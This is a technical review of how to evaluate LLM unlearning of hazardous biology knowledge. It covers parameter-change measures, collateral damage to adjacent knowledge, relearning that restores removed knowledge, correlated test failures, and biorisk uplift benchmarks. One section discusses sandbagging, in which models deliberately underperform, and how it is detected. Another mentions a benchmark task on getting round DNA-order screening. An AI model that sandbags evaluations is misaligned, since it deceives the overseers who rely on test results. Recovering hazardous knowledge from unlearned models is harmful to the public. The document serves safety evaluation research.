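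Unlearning can break this link between general and hazardous-biology scores. After RMU, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four ordinary models, scored 64.7 percent on the general subjects. A straight line fitted to the four models' original scores predicts about 69 percent on hazardous biology at that level, but the RMU version scored 32.9. With gradient ascent instead of RMU, Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.8 percent on general subjects and 24.7 on hazardous biology. Both scores are near chance, so the loss of general ability is enough to explain the low hazardous-biology score.

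### Parameter change and the adjacency gap

TRIAGE (Ataee and Triantafillou, September 2026) is a framework for checking whether unlearning changed a model mainly on the target or more widely. It uses target text (C_F), adjacent text (C_A) and general text (C_G). For WMDP, C_F is writing on biosecurity and cybersecurity, C_A is writing on ordinary bioscience and programming, and C_G is Wikipedia articles.

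The main measure, Concept Fisher or CoFi, is based on Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to each of its parameters. For parameter i and a body of text C,

$$\hat F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal L(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

where 𝓛 is the model's prediction error on a text x. The value is large if a small change in the parameter would change the error considerably. Ataee and Triantafillou calculate it for the main weight matrices in every layer, once for the base model θ and once for the unlearned model θ′, and take the relative difference:

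$$\Delta\mathrm{CoFi}(C)=\frac{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)-\hat F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)\rVert}\times100\%$$

The adjacency gap is the change on the target text minus the change on the adjacent text:

$$\mathrm{AdjGap}=\Delta\mathrm{CoFi}(C_F)-\Delta\mathrm{CoFi}(C_A)$$

A positive gap means that the update affected the target more than its neighbours. Each run then goes into the first of these classes whose condition it meets:

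- *No-op*: the change is below 1.5 percent on every body of text.
- *Globally destructive*: the change on general text is above 1 percent and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two changes.
- *Partially localised*: the change is larger on the target text than on the adjacent text.
- *Collateral dominant*: the change is at least as large on the adjacent text.

Ataee and Triantafillou chose 0.75 as the cut-off because no WMDP run had a ratio between 0.66 and 0.85. On TOFU, however, two runs with Zephyr-7B had ratios of 0.69 and 0.72, so their class depends on where in that range the cut-off lies. A second measure, based on the curvature of the prediction error, is not used in the classification. Its value is 22 to 29 percent even for methods that left Llama-3.1-8B practically unchanged, so only much higher values are meaningful.

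The team tested 12 unlearning methods on four models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, using WMDP, TOFU and MUSE, which tests the removal of news articles and books. They tested the largest model on only part of this material. The same method could fall into different classes in different runs. On WMDP, for example, RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B, partially localised on two Llama models and collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B.

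The benchmark mattered just as much. Most methods were no-ops on TOFU, which could mean success or failure, because its facts come from a short fine-tuning run and may need little change to remove. On the MUSE books, NPO changed Llama-3.1-8B by 13.29 percent on the target text and only 0.03 percent on the adjacent text. NPO may look this precise because the adjacent books were easy to leave unaffected. In one comparison of the parameters with the highest Fisher values, the adjacent books shared about 54 percent with the target books and about 75 percent with general English text. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that the target and adjacent texts in WMDP have more in common, which may make WMDP the harder test.

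### Twelve methods on one model

The next table gives the WMDP results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first three number columns show ΔCoFi, and the last three show the percentage of the base model's accuracy lost. The accuracy columns cover the WMDP questions (target), virology, college biology and computer security (adjacent), and the rest of MMLU (general).

| Method | Class | Change, target | Change, adjacent | Change, general | Loss, target | Loss, adjacent | Loss, general |
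|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | No-op | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Obliviate | No-op | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| RSV | No-op | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.23 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RMU | Partially localised | 7.05 | 6.04 | 0.24 | 48.4 | 27.9 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive-RMU | Collateral dominant | 6.43 | 6.62 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 49.2 | 6.5 |
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 6.06 | 12.24 | 1.85 | 29.4 | 16.4 | 4.3 |
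| SimNPO | Collateral dominant | 6.56 | 11.62 | 2.20 | 32.0 | 22.9 | 7.5 |
| DPO | Collateral dominant | 7.60 | 17.82 | 0.22 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| LoKU+FILA | Globally destructive | 14.21 | 14.41 | 12.20 | 58.9 | 59.0 | 61.5 |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 4.17 | 6.86 | 15.26 | 55.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Gradient difference | Globally destructive | 2.81 | 4.69 | 11.40 | 55.1 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
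| SPUL | Globally destructive | 5.24 | 5.54 | 21.87 | 55.1 | 59.0 | 63.6 |

RMU cut target accuracy by 48.4 percent and adjacent accuracy by 27.9 percent, while general accuracy hardly changed. A developer who reported only WMDP and MMLU scores would have missed the adjacent loss. When only accuracy above chance is counted, RMU removed about 86 percent of the target knowledge and 41 percent of the adjacent knowledge. It was therefore more selective than it appears from raw accuracy, but still far from precise.

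The adjacent figures come from samples of about 40 questions, so a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 15 points. Ataee and Triantafillou also give results for the full question sets, which lead to a different conclusion about biology. RMU's model scored 74 percent in college biology and 49 percent in virology, compared with 77 and 53 for the ATU model, which was almost identical to the base model. In computer security, RMU's model scored 58 percent and the ATU model 82, so most of RMU's adjacent loss was in computing. Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU, kept college biology at 71 percent but reduced virology to 31, close to chance, and averaging the two subjects would have hidden most of that loss.

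### The results as a multitrait-multimethod matrix

The twelve runs also make a small matrix. The traits are damage to target, adjacent and general knowledge, and the methods are parameter change and lost accuracy. These correlations are calculated from the table above, with the validity values in bold:

| | Change, target | Change, adjacent | Change, general | Loss, target | Loss, adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
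| Change, adjacent | .83 | | | | |
| Change, general | .23 | .06 | | | |
| Loss, target | **.60** | .31 | .66 | | |
| Loss, adjacent | .50 | **.22** | .79 | .96 | |
| Loss, general | .32 | .13 | **.94** | .73 | .87 |

General damage easily meets Campbell and Fiske's first three criteria. Its validity value of .94 is the highest in its row and column, though this mostly reflects the contrast between four collapsed models and eight others. Target damage meets the criteria less well. Parameter change on the target text correlates at .60 with lost target accuracy but at .83 with parameter change on the adjacent text. The validity value for adjacent damage is only .22, whereas lost adjacent accuracy correlates at .79 with parameter change on general text.

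The correlation of .96 is also a problem for behavioural tests. Methods that removed more target accuracy nearly always removed more adjacent accuracy too, so these runs give little basis for separating the two traits.

Ataee and Triantafillou calculate a behavioural gap by subtracting the adjacent loss of accuracy from the target loss. Its correlation with the adjacency gap is −.13. The two gaps have opposite signs for Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO and DPO, because accuracy fell more on the target but the parameters changed more on the adjacent text. DPO is the most extreme case, with a change of 17.82 percent on adjacent text and a loss of only 6.6 percent in adjacent accuracy.

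With twelve runs, the correlation of −.13 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.65 to .48, and leaving out RMU alone would change the correlation to −.53. Three of the runs changed almost nothing and four destroyed the model, so only five provide much evidence about selectivity. Some of the opposite signs are also doubtful, because Adaptive-RMU's adjacency gap of −0.19 is well within its margin of error and DPO's behavioural gap of 2.7 points is small for samples of this size. Subtracting two closely related scores also leaves mostly noise, which pushes any correlation between gaps towards zero.

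Even a precise correlation near zero would not show which measure was wrong. CoFi records a change in sensitivity, which can come from removal, suppression or a rearrangement that affects no answers. On Qwen3-32B, NPO changed the model by 9.96 percent on the target text and made the model many orders of magnitude less likely to produce that text, yet accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 81.5 to 83.0 percent. The multiple-choice questions, in turn, may miss damage that would appear in written answers. The two measures also use different material, since the adjacent text covers bioscience in general and the adjacent questions cover three particular subjects.

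Ataee and Triantafillou propose the adjacency gap as a way to pick out models that need further testing, and do not claim that it predicts behavioural damage. They count its lack of overlap with accuracy in its favour, but that argument is weak by itself, because a column of random numbers would also be unrelated to accuracy. The case for the gap would be stronger if it predicted some later observation that multiple-choice accuracy did not, such as poor written answers on adjacent subjects.

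### Collapse mistaken for robustness

Ataee and Triantafillou then gave the unlearned models a small, fixed amount of further training on forget-set text. This table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after that training, with the target score averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B's base scores were 57 (target) and 66 (general), and Zephyr-7B's were 55 and 60.

| Model and method | Target, before → after | General, before → after |
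|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU | 29 → 57 | 65 → 65 |
| Llama, Adaptive-RMU | 26 → 56 | 61 → 65 |
| Llama, NPO | 40 → 56 | 63 → 65 |
| Llama, SimNPO | 39 → 56 | 61 → 65 |
| Llama, DPO | 52 → 58 | 64 → 66 |
| Llama, LoKU+FILA | 23 → 25 | 25 → 26 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 26 → 26 | 27 → 29 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 26 → 26 | 24 → 26 |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 25 → 41 | 26 → 55 |

The first five models, which had seemed selective when judged by accuracy, regained at least 95 percent of what they had lost. There was no control model that had never been trained on the target knowledge, but new learning probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because RMU's model gave about 465 more correct biology answers after training on only a small sample of papers.

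The three collapsed Llama models relearned almost no hazardous biology, but this is not evidence that the knowledge was gone, because the general score shows that the models had stopped working. On the target score alone, they look like the most thoroughly unlearned models in the study. Gradient ascent had the highest robustness score in Open-MMUnlearning because it, too, had left the model unable to work.

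The gradient ascent run on Zephyr-7B is an exception to the rule that collapsed models stay collapsed. Further training on text about the target partly repaired the model, raising its target score by 16.5 points and more than doubling its general score. A small amount of text on one subject could not have taught Zephyr to answer questions about law or history, so much of what it knew must have survived the collapse. A collapsed model can therefore still hold the hazardous knowledge, and someone who repairs it may get that knowledge back.

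A model may fail to relearn the target knowledge because its general ability to learn was damaged. To check for this, an investigator can give it the same amount of training on a harmless subject it doesn't know. If it can't learn that subject either, its failure to relearn the target doesn't show whether the target knowledge was removed. If it learns the harmless subject normally but learns the target no faster than a model never trained on the target, that is good evidence of removal.

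Ataee and Triantafillou also report that parameter change on the target text correlates at .76 with later recovery among the eight Llama models that had not collapsed. This correlation depends on the three no-op runs, which had changed little and so had nothing to recover. Among the other five, the correlation is about −.42. Those five regained nearly all the accuracy they had lost, so the size of each recovery mostly reflects the size of the loss.

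### Where hazardous biology ends

All these comparisons assume that someone can sort knowledge into target and adjacent. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for overlapping material, gives an example that is hard to sort, the question of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraine. The question is medical, but Botox's active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential weapon. If an unlearned model fails this question, one evaluator could count the failure as successful unlearning and another as collateral damage.

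Ataee and Triantafillou require that no adjacent item depend on information the developer wants removed, and point out that no automatic check can establish this. Whoever defines the target therefore has to decide which questions qualify as adjacent, ideally before testing and with several experts sorting the questions independently. Questions the experts disagree about can form a third group with its own score, so that they don't count for or against the claim unnoticed.

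BLUR also tests prompts that mix the two kinds of material. In one test, Hu and colleagues replaced a wrong option in MMLU questions with a term common in the WMDP forget set, leaving the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell from 61.0 to 49.7 percent for an RMU model but changed by less than 2 points for models treated with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. A single term was apparently enough to trigger RMU's disruption, so some of its losses in adjacent subjects may come from the words in the questions rather than from missing knowledge.

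Another test paired a question about the target with an ordinary question in one prompt and measured how much of the base model's answer to the ordinary question survived in the unlearned model's reply. For SCRUB on WMDP, the overlap was .33 when the ordinary question stood alone and .10 when it was paired. The other methods showed similar drops. However, the comparison doesn't control for the possibility that the base model might also answer the ordinary question more briefly when given both.

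Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They took keywords from WMDP's biology texts, had a language model write ordinary questions about them, and graded the written answers from 1 to 10. On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the MMLU score only from 58.5 to 57.4 percent, but the average grade on 105 adjacent questions fell from 7.8 to 4.5. After unlearning, 45.7 percent of the answers to these questions got the lowest grade, which usually means an incomplete or meaningless reply, compared with none before unlearning. For example, the unlearned model couldn't coherently explain how virology relates to other sciences.

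The paper's most striking figure, a 98.7 percent failure rate, comes from questions selected because they produced bad answers. Ko and colleagues trained another model to search for such questions, kept those with the worst answers, and graded the unlearned model on 75 of them. The result shows that failures exist beyond topics obviously related to the target knowledge, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

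The 45.7 percent also depends on which questions counted as outside the target knowledge. Of the 1,000 original questions, only 105 remained after filtering out those that were invalid or that the forget set could help answer. So few remained probably because the forget set consists of research papers, which contain a lot of harmless biology. A harmless fact that appears in one of those papers was therefore treated as knowledge the model was meant to forget. If the claim is that only a dangerous concept was removed, the model should still know that fact, so the test left out many relevant questions.

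Other definitions of adjacency would select different questions. TRIAGE uses school subjects for its accuracy tests. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which extends this work to models that process images, looks for harmless inputs whose internal representations in the model are close to those of the forget set. Using more than one definition reduces the chance that a method looks precise only because the test missed the damage.

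Adding the failed questions to the retain set doesn't reliably solve the problem. Ko and colleagues tried this with LLMU, a gradient-ascent method they had used to remove a different set of harmful material. The share of adjacent questions with the lowest grade fell from 38.5 percent to 8.1 percent after the first round, rose to 65.2 percent after the second and fell to 27.6 percent after the third, and each round left new failures elsewhere. A developer who repairs a model this way has to test it on fresh adjacent questions, because a good score on the questions used for the repair may not extend to the rest of the field.

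## How much agreement between methods is worth when they share flaws

An investigator may test an unlearned model in several ways and find no hazardous knowledge each time. How much this agreement adds to a single result depends on whether the tests tend to go wrong on the same models.

### The value of four null results

Suppose each of four tests misses retained knowledge 30 percent of the time and always comes back null when the knowledge is absent. Before testing, the investigator thinks it equally likely that the knowledge remains and that it is gone. If m is the probability that all four tests miss knowledge that is there, then after four nulls

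$$P(\text{knowledge remains})=\frac{0.5\,m}{0.5\,m+0.5}=\frac{m}{1+m}$$

With independent misses, m is 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, which leaves a 0.8 percent chance that the knowledge remains.

Now suppose a shared flaw makes all four tests miss together in 20 percent of the cases where knowledge remains. For each test to keep its overall miss rate of 30 percent, it has to miss 12.5 percent of the other cases, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. Then

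$$m=0.2+0.8\times0.125^4\approx0.2002$$

and the chance that the knowledge remains is about 17 percent. That is some twenty times higher, although no single test has got worse.

| Number of null results | Knowledge remains, independent misses (%) | Knowledge remains, shared flaw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 16.7 |

More tests with the same flaw can't lower the figure below 16.7 percent. A fifth test that also misses 30 percent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to 5.7 percent.

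An even prior is also generous to the claim of removal, given how often researchers have recovered knowledge from unlearned models. For an investigator who starts out 80 percent sure that the knowledge remains, four null results lower that probability to 3 percent if the methods miss independently, but only to 44 percent if they share the flaw.

The shared flaw also makes the tests look better, because they agree more often. When knowledge remains, two tests with independent misses agree 58 percent of the time, and two tests with the shared flaw agree 82.5 percent of the time. An investigator who chose tests by their agreement would pick the flawed pair.

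### Method effects across 56 benchmarks

In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues measured how much of the agreement between AI benchmarks comes from shared methods. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, they ran 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks.

Campbell and Fiske's matrix requires every trait to be measured by every method, but existing benchmarks don't cover every combination. Desai and colleagues instead labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning or refusal. They then compared the average correlation between model rankings on benchmarks that shared a concept with the average for benchmarks of different concepts.

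The analysis excluded eight benchmarks. The best models hardly differed from the median on four of them, and scores on the other four depended mostly on whether a model followed the required answer format. One of these four required single-word answers, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

Among the remaining 48, safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed weakly. Their average correlation was .29 lower than that of capability benchmarks, and many pairs of benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content had correlations near or below zero. The benchmarks may be poor, or a word such as "bias" may cover several different things. Desai and colleagues don't treat the low correlations as proof that the benchmarks are badly built.

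The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. With summarisation left out, two benchmarks of the same capability correlated no more highly, on average, than two benchmarks of different capabilities. A check on individual questions gave the same result for reasoning and knowledge. In this check, Desai and colleagues compared how well two statistical models predicted answers they had held back. One gave each language model a single ability for both benchmarks in a pair, and the other gave it a separate ability for each.

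Using separate abilities for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark raised the AUC of the predictions by only .011, less than the .016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The gain was .062 for refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), so the check can separate concepts that clearly differ.

The team measured the effect of method using benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They regressed the correlation between each pair of benchmarks on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format, which was multiple choice, exact match with a reference answer, or grading by a language model. The coefficient was .275 for shared format and .138 for shared concept. When the team distinguished only between grading by a language model and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to .526 and the coefficient for concept fell to −.058.

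The .526 is hard to interpret because format and concept nearly coincide in this group of benchmarks. Every benchmark with a model judge tested refusal, and only one refusal test, the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, didn't use a judge. Its rankings clustered with those of other multiple-choice tests, as expected if format affects rankings, but one benchmark is weak evidence for separating the effects of format and concept. Replacing the default judge with another language model hardly changed the result, though the team could do this for only four sources of questions.

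The bias benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison because several of them score gender and race separately, so the target group can serve as the trait and the benchmark as the method. Correlations between scores for different groups on the same benchmark were, on average, .72 higher than correlations between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. The benchmarks therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's third criterion by a wide margin.

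Desai and colleagues did not control for the general factor, which can hide real differences between capabilities. Suppose it accounts for 75 percent of the variance in every capability benchmark. If two reasoning benchmarks correlate at .80, and a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark at .77, reasoning and knowledge look almost identical. Removing the general factor would change the correlations to .20 and .08. Desai and colleagues suggest this kind of correction for future work.

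Benchmarks with different formats also differ in content, so the design is not fully crossed, which is a separate weakness. Researchers can use a crossed design when they write the tests themselves. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) compared three methods of measuring six facets of personality in simulated users. Of 360 tests, 99 percent met the first criterion, convergent validity, but only 68 percent also met the second and third.

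WMDP was among the 48 benchmarks, and its results show that counting refusals as wrong can make a capability look as if it has been removed. The team scored refusals this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 sampled WMDP questions. Even if it had answered all the others correctly, it would have scored 33.4 percent, close to the 31.2 percent that Zephyr-7B scored on the biology questions after RMU.

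### Language models' reports about themselves

Researchers have also applied the matrix to what language models write about their own behaviour. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared models' scores on two personality questionnaires. Both questionnaires rely on self-reports, so agreement between them can't show that the models behave as their answers describe.

Contreras added methods of a different kind in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Each model rated itself on statements about its behaviour, and 151 people and three language-model judges rated the models' replies to ordinary requests. Averaged across five traits, human ratings correlated at .51 with the judges' ratings but at only .09 with the models' self-reports.

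For one trait, "responsiveness", self-reports correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings and at .18 with the human ratings. An evaluator who saw only the first correlation would have thought the questionnaire fairly valid. The difference between the two correlations is suggestive at most, because its p-value of .04 comes from a single uncorrected test on 25 models. If the difference is real, language models may share something that affects both how they describe themselves and how they grade others, and adding more model judges would not reveal it.

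### Flaws that tests of removal can share

At least five features can make tests of an unlearned model agree for the wrong reason.

| Shared feature | How it produces false agreement | Added method that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The same source questions, reworded | Every version covers the same facts and may keep the same clues | New questions that other experts write from other sources |
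| The same judge | One model grades every reply and misses correct technical answers | Blind grading of a sample by human specialists |
| The same scoring format after different elicitation | A model that can't use lettered options fails each time | Written answers after every kind of elicitation |
| The same forget corpus | Unlearning, probing and relearning all use the same papers, so knowledge from elsewhere goes untested | Questions and training text on the same subject from outside the corpus |
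| One trigger | A single term in the prompt disrupts the model, whatever the question | Harmless questions that contain the target vocabulary, and target questions that avoid it |

The forget corpus matters because unlearning may depend on very little of it. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to Zephyr-7B with random samples of WMDP's biology forget set. A 5 percent sample lowered the WMDP score almost as much as the full set if training ran longer. Even 1 percent was enough after more than 70 passes through the sample. MMLU scores held up throughout.

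A random 5% of the papers can't contain all the facts in the test, so RMU can't have removed those facts one by one. Pal and colleagues found that keywords from the papers accounted for much of the effect. Unlearning may teach the model to react to the field's vocabulary, in which case any test that uses this vocabulary would trigger the reaction. The result doesn't rule out a broader loss of knowledge, since training on a few papers could also damage what the model knows about the rest of the subject. Plain-language questions on material outside the corpus would help distinguish these explanations.

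Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, measured how much a single trigger term disrupts unlearned models. They used a test much like BLUR's, with a forget-set term as one of the wrong options in MMLU questions. Compared with the base model, accuracy fell by 19.0 percent for RMU and by an average of 23.3 percent across RMU and two variants. It fell by an average of 43.3 percent across six versions of NPO, SimNPO and DPO. BLUR's test had found almost no loss for NPO, so the effect probably depends on how engineers run NPO.

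Multiple-choice questions, reworded questions and written answers would all contain such terms. A probe can share the flaw too, because the disruption begins in the activations it reads.

Harmless questions that contain target vocabulary show whether the vocabulary triggers failures, but a model that answers them well may still have the target knowledge. Dang and colleagues added random noise to the model's activations on retain text during unlearning, which recovered part of the lost MMLU accuracy. WMDP scores stayed about as low as before, and the researchers say this technique does not erase the knowledge either. The investigator therefore also needs target questions that avoid the vocabulary.

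Changing the judge works only if the new one makes different mistakes, and a second language model may make the same ones. A scoring rule that uses no judge, such as the probability the model assigns to the full correct answer, is a cheaper check than human grading.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that deliberately does badly on tests, which AI researchers call sandbagging, would create a shared artifact across all behavioural methods. It could choose wrong letters, write wrong answers and claim ignorance when the investigator rewords the question. The methods would agree closely because the same policy would determine every result. Such a model is one of the 20 percent of cases in the earlier calculation in which all four tests miss together.

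Clinical psychologists face a similar problem with people who may be feigning memory loss. In a forced-choice test, the examinee chooses between two equally plausible answers to each question and guesses when unsure. Someone with real amnesia should get about half right. An examinee who scores significantly lower probably knows the answers, because consistently avoiding them requires recognising them. *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment* describes the same test for suspects who deny knowing facts that only a guilty person should know, a case closer to a removal claim.

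*Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) describes a man who said he couldn't remember killing his girlfriend. Ten forensic psychologists who didn't know the answers to 25 questions about the crime picked the most plausible options. Five questions proved guessable and were dropped, leaving 20. The panel served the same purpose as a model that was never trained on the capability. The man got 14 of the 20 questions wrong, and a person who guessed would get at least that many wrong 5.8 percent of the time.

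Jelicic concludes that there was less than a 6 percent chance that the amnesia was genuine. This conclusion confuses the probability of the score if the amnesia is genuine with the probability that the amnesia is genuine given the score. The second probability also depends on how often people who feign amnesia score this low and on the other evidence, which in this case included a high score on a questionnaire about improbable symptoms.

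Many people who feign a deficit avoid low scores. In *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) report that forced choice tests in laboratory studies detect 40 to 60 percent of feigners and correctly classify about 95 percent of genuine cases. About 40 percent of feigners choose wrong answers on purpose, but 45 to 50 percent mix right and wrong answers to score near chance. If the test detects half the feigners, a score below chance multiplies the odds of feigning by 10, while a score at chance divides them by only 1.9.

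In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether small language models score below chance when told to underperform. Three models, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, each answered 500 ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. None of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored below chance, which was 10 percent. Two models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, scored between 15.6 and 41.8 percent, compared with 26.4 to 57.6 percent under normal instructions.

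When told to pick the least likely answer, the two models that had ignored the first instruction scored below chance in most subjects, as low as 2.4 percent. They could recognise correct answers and avoid them, but a general instruction to do badly didn't make them do so. Testing only for scores below chance would have missed Llama-3-8B's underperformance.

Llama-3-8B had mostly been choosing letters from the middle of the list. Cacioli's *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) repeated the test with the options rotated. The model chose E for 51.2 percent of the questions in the original order and for 49.9 percent after rotation. In the rotated version, its accuracy was 72.1 percent when the correct answer was at E and 4.3 percent when the correct answer was at A.

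The distribution of answer letters is therefore an easy additional measurement, though Cacioli has demonstrated it in only one small model with an explicit instruction. A skewed distribution doesn't establish intent, since the damaged NPO model that Gu and colleagues tested also favoured one position. A more capable model might also spread its wrong answers evenly across the letters.

Further training and probing depend less on whether the model answers as well as it can, so they are the natural methods to add. An investigator still has to check that they work on models that underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) built models that do better when the prompt contains a password. The password had to raise the score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task, without containing any help with the task. The gain proves that a model that scores badly without the password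 still has the ability.

Investigators can also use such models to estimate how often a set of tests fails together. If they run four tests on 50 models with hidden knowledge and at least one test detects it in every model, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate at which all four miss is about 6 percent. If the odds that a new model retains the knowledge are even before testing, four null results could still leave a 5.5 percent chance that it does. Lowering that to 1 percent would take about 300 such models, and their knowledge would have to be hidden in the same ways as in the model under test.

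## Whether the benchmarks measure dangerous capability

An unlearned model might still help someone cause harm even if every test gave sound evidence that it had lost the knowledge in WMDP. WMDP covers facts that lead up to dangerous work, but a person doing that work would also have to plan it, find out why experiments fail and handle equipment. A model could help with all of this and look up the missing facts, much as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used facts supplied in the prompt.

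*Content validity* is how fully a test covers the important parts of what it is meant to measure. *Criterion validity* is how closely its scores match an outside measure of real performance. For dangerous capability, the obvious criterion is how much a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks.

Few benchmark developers collect evidence of either kind. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27 percent chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain. About 31 percent of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The percentages are approximate because agreement was only moderate (.52) on the 46 papers that two reviewers coded.

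### Knowledge, troubleshooting and agentic tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model has to pick out all the true ones. Guessing rarely succeeds. Even with four statements, each equally likely to be true or false, a guesser is right only about 6 percent of the time, so low scores are easier to interpret than on WMDP. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that the best model in the original study scored 43.8 percent, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1 percent. They add that such a score does not show that a model can carry out an experiment from start to finish.

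Agentic tests let a model use software tools and then check what it produces. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has three tasks: designing DNA fragments, getting round the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and programming a laboratory robot. Eight models each attempted every task ten times, and paid biologists with programming skills attempted the same tasks without AI. The biologists averaged .33, .22 and .20 out of 1. Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks.

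That statement can't cover every model. Three of the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, refused every attempt at the second task, so nobody knows how well they would have done. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score for fragment design, but that score excludes the more than half of attempts it refused. Excluding refusals is better than counting them as failures, though it leaves small samples.

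Liu and colleagues also collected some evidence of criterion validity. They had an older model, o4-mini-high, write programs for a real robot while a person passed error messages back to the model. All three experiments produced the intended DNA. This connects scores on the robot task to a physical result, although three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the three tasks cover only some of the steps towards harm.

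More realistic tests are usually harder. *LABBench2* (2026) revised an earlier set of biology research tasks to require written answers and the use of files or searches, and accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percent, depending on the model. In *TwinLab-Bench* (November 2026), models design experiments on simulated copies of real laboratories. The strongest model averages below 50 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without a test that could rule out the alternatives. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw data from routine experiments.

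| Test | Abilities sampled | Form of the answer | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Facts related to hazardous work | One of four options | Planning, troubleshooting, use of tools, physical work |
| VCT | Solving practical laboratory problems | All the true statements in a list | Long projects, use of tools, physical work |
| ABC-Bench | Design and automation with software | A file or program that a computer checks | Most other steps towards harm, manual work |
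| TwinLab-Bench | Designing experiments | A series of decisions in a simulated laboratory | Physical work |

A benchmark that covers every step can still hide differences in risk if its score is an average. Suppose a project has five essential steps, and a model gives good enough help on each with probability .9. The chance of getting through all five is .9⁵, or 59 percent. If unlearning lowers one step to .1, the average falls to .74 and the overall chance to about 7 percent. If unlearning instead lowers all five steps to .74, the average is the same but the overall chance is 22 percent. The first result is much safer, unless the user can get help with the missing step elsewhere.

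### Trials of novices in the laboratory

Researchers use the term *uplift* for the help a model gives. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes its most common meaning as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. Measuring uplift properly requires a control group with the same resources except for the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial with hands-on laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.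 The main outcome was completing the three core tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio .79, 95% interval .24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | Ratio 1.25, p = .059 |
| A typical task, all data pooled | – | – | Ratio 1.42, 95% interval .74 to 2.62 |

The interval in the first row runs from a large reduction to more than a doubling, so it does not show that models made no difference. The trial's planners had expected about 19 percent of the control group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate in the last row is more precise but comes from an analysis designed after the results were in. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

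These models had done very well in written tests. One of them, o3, had beaten 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the trial's authors (METR, 2026).

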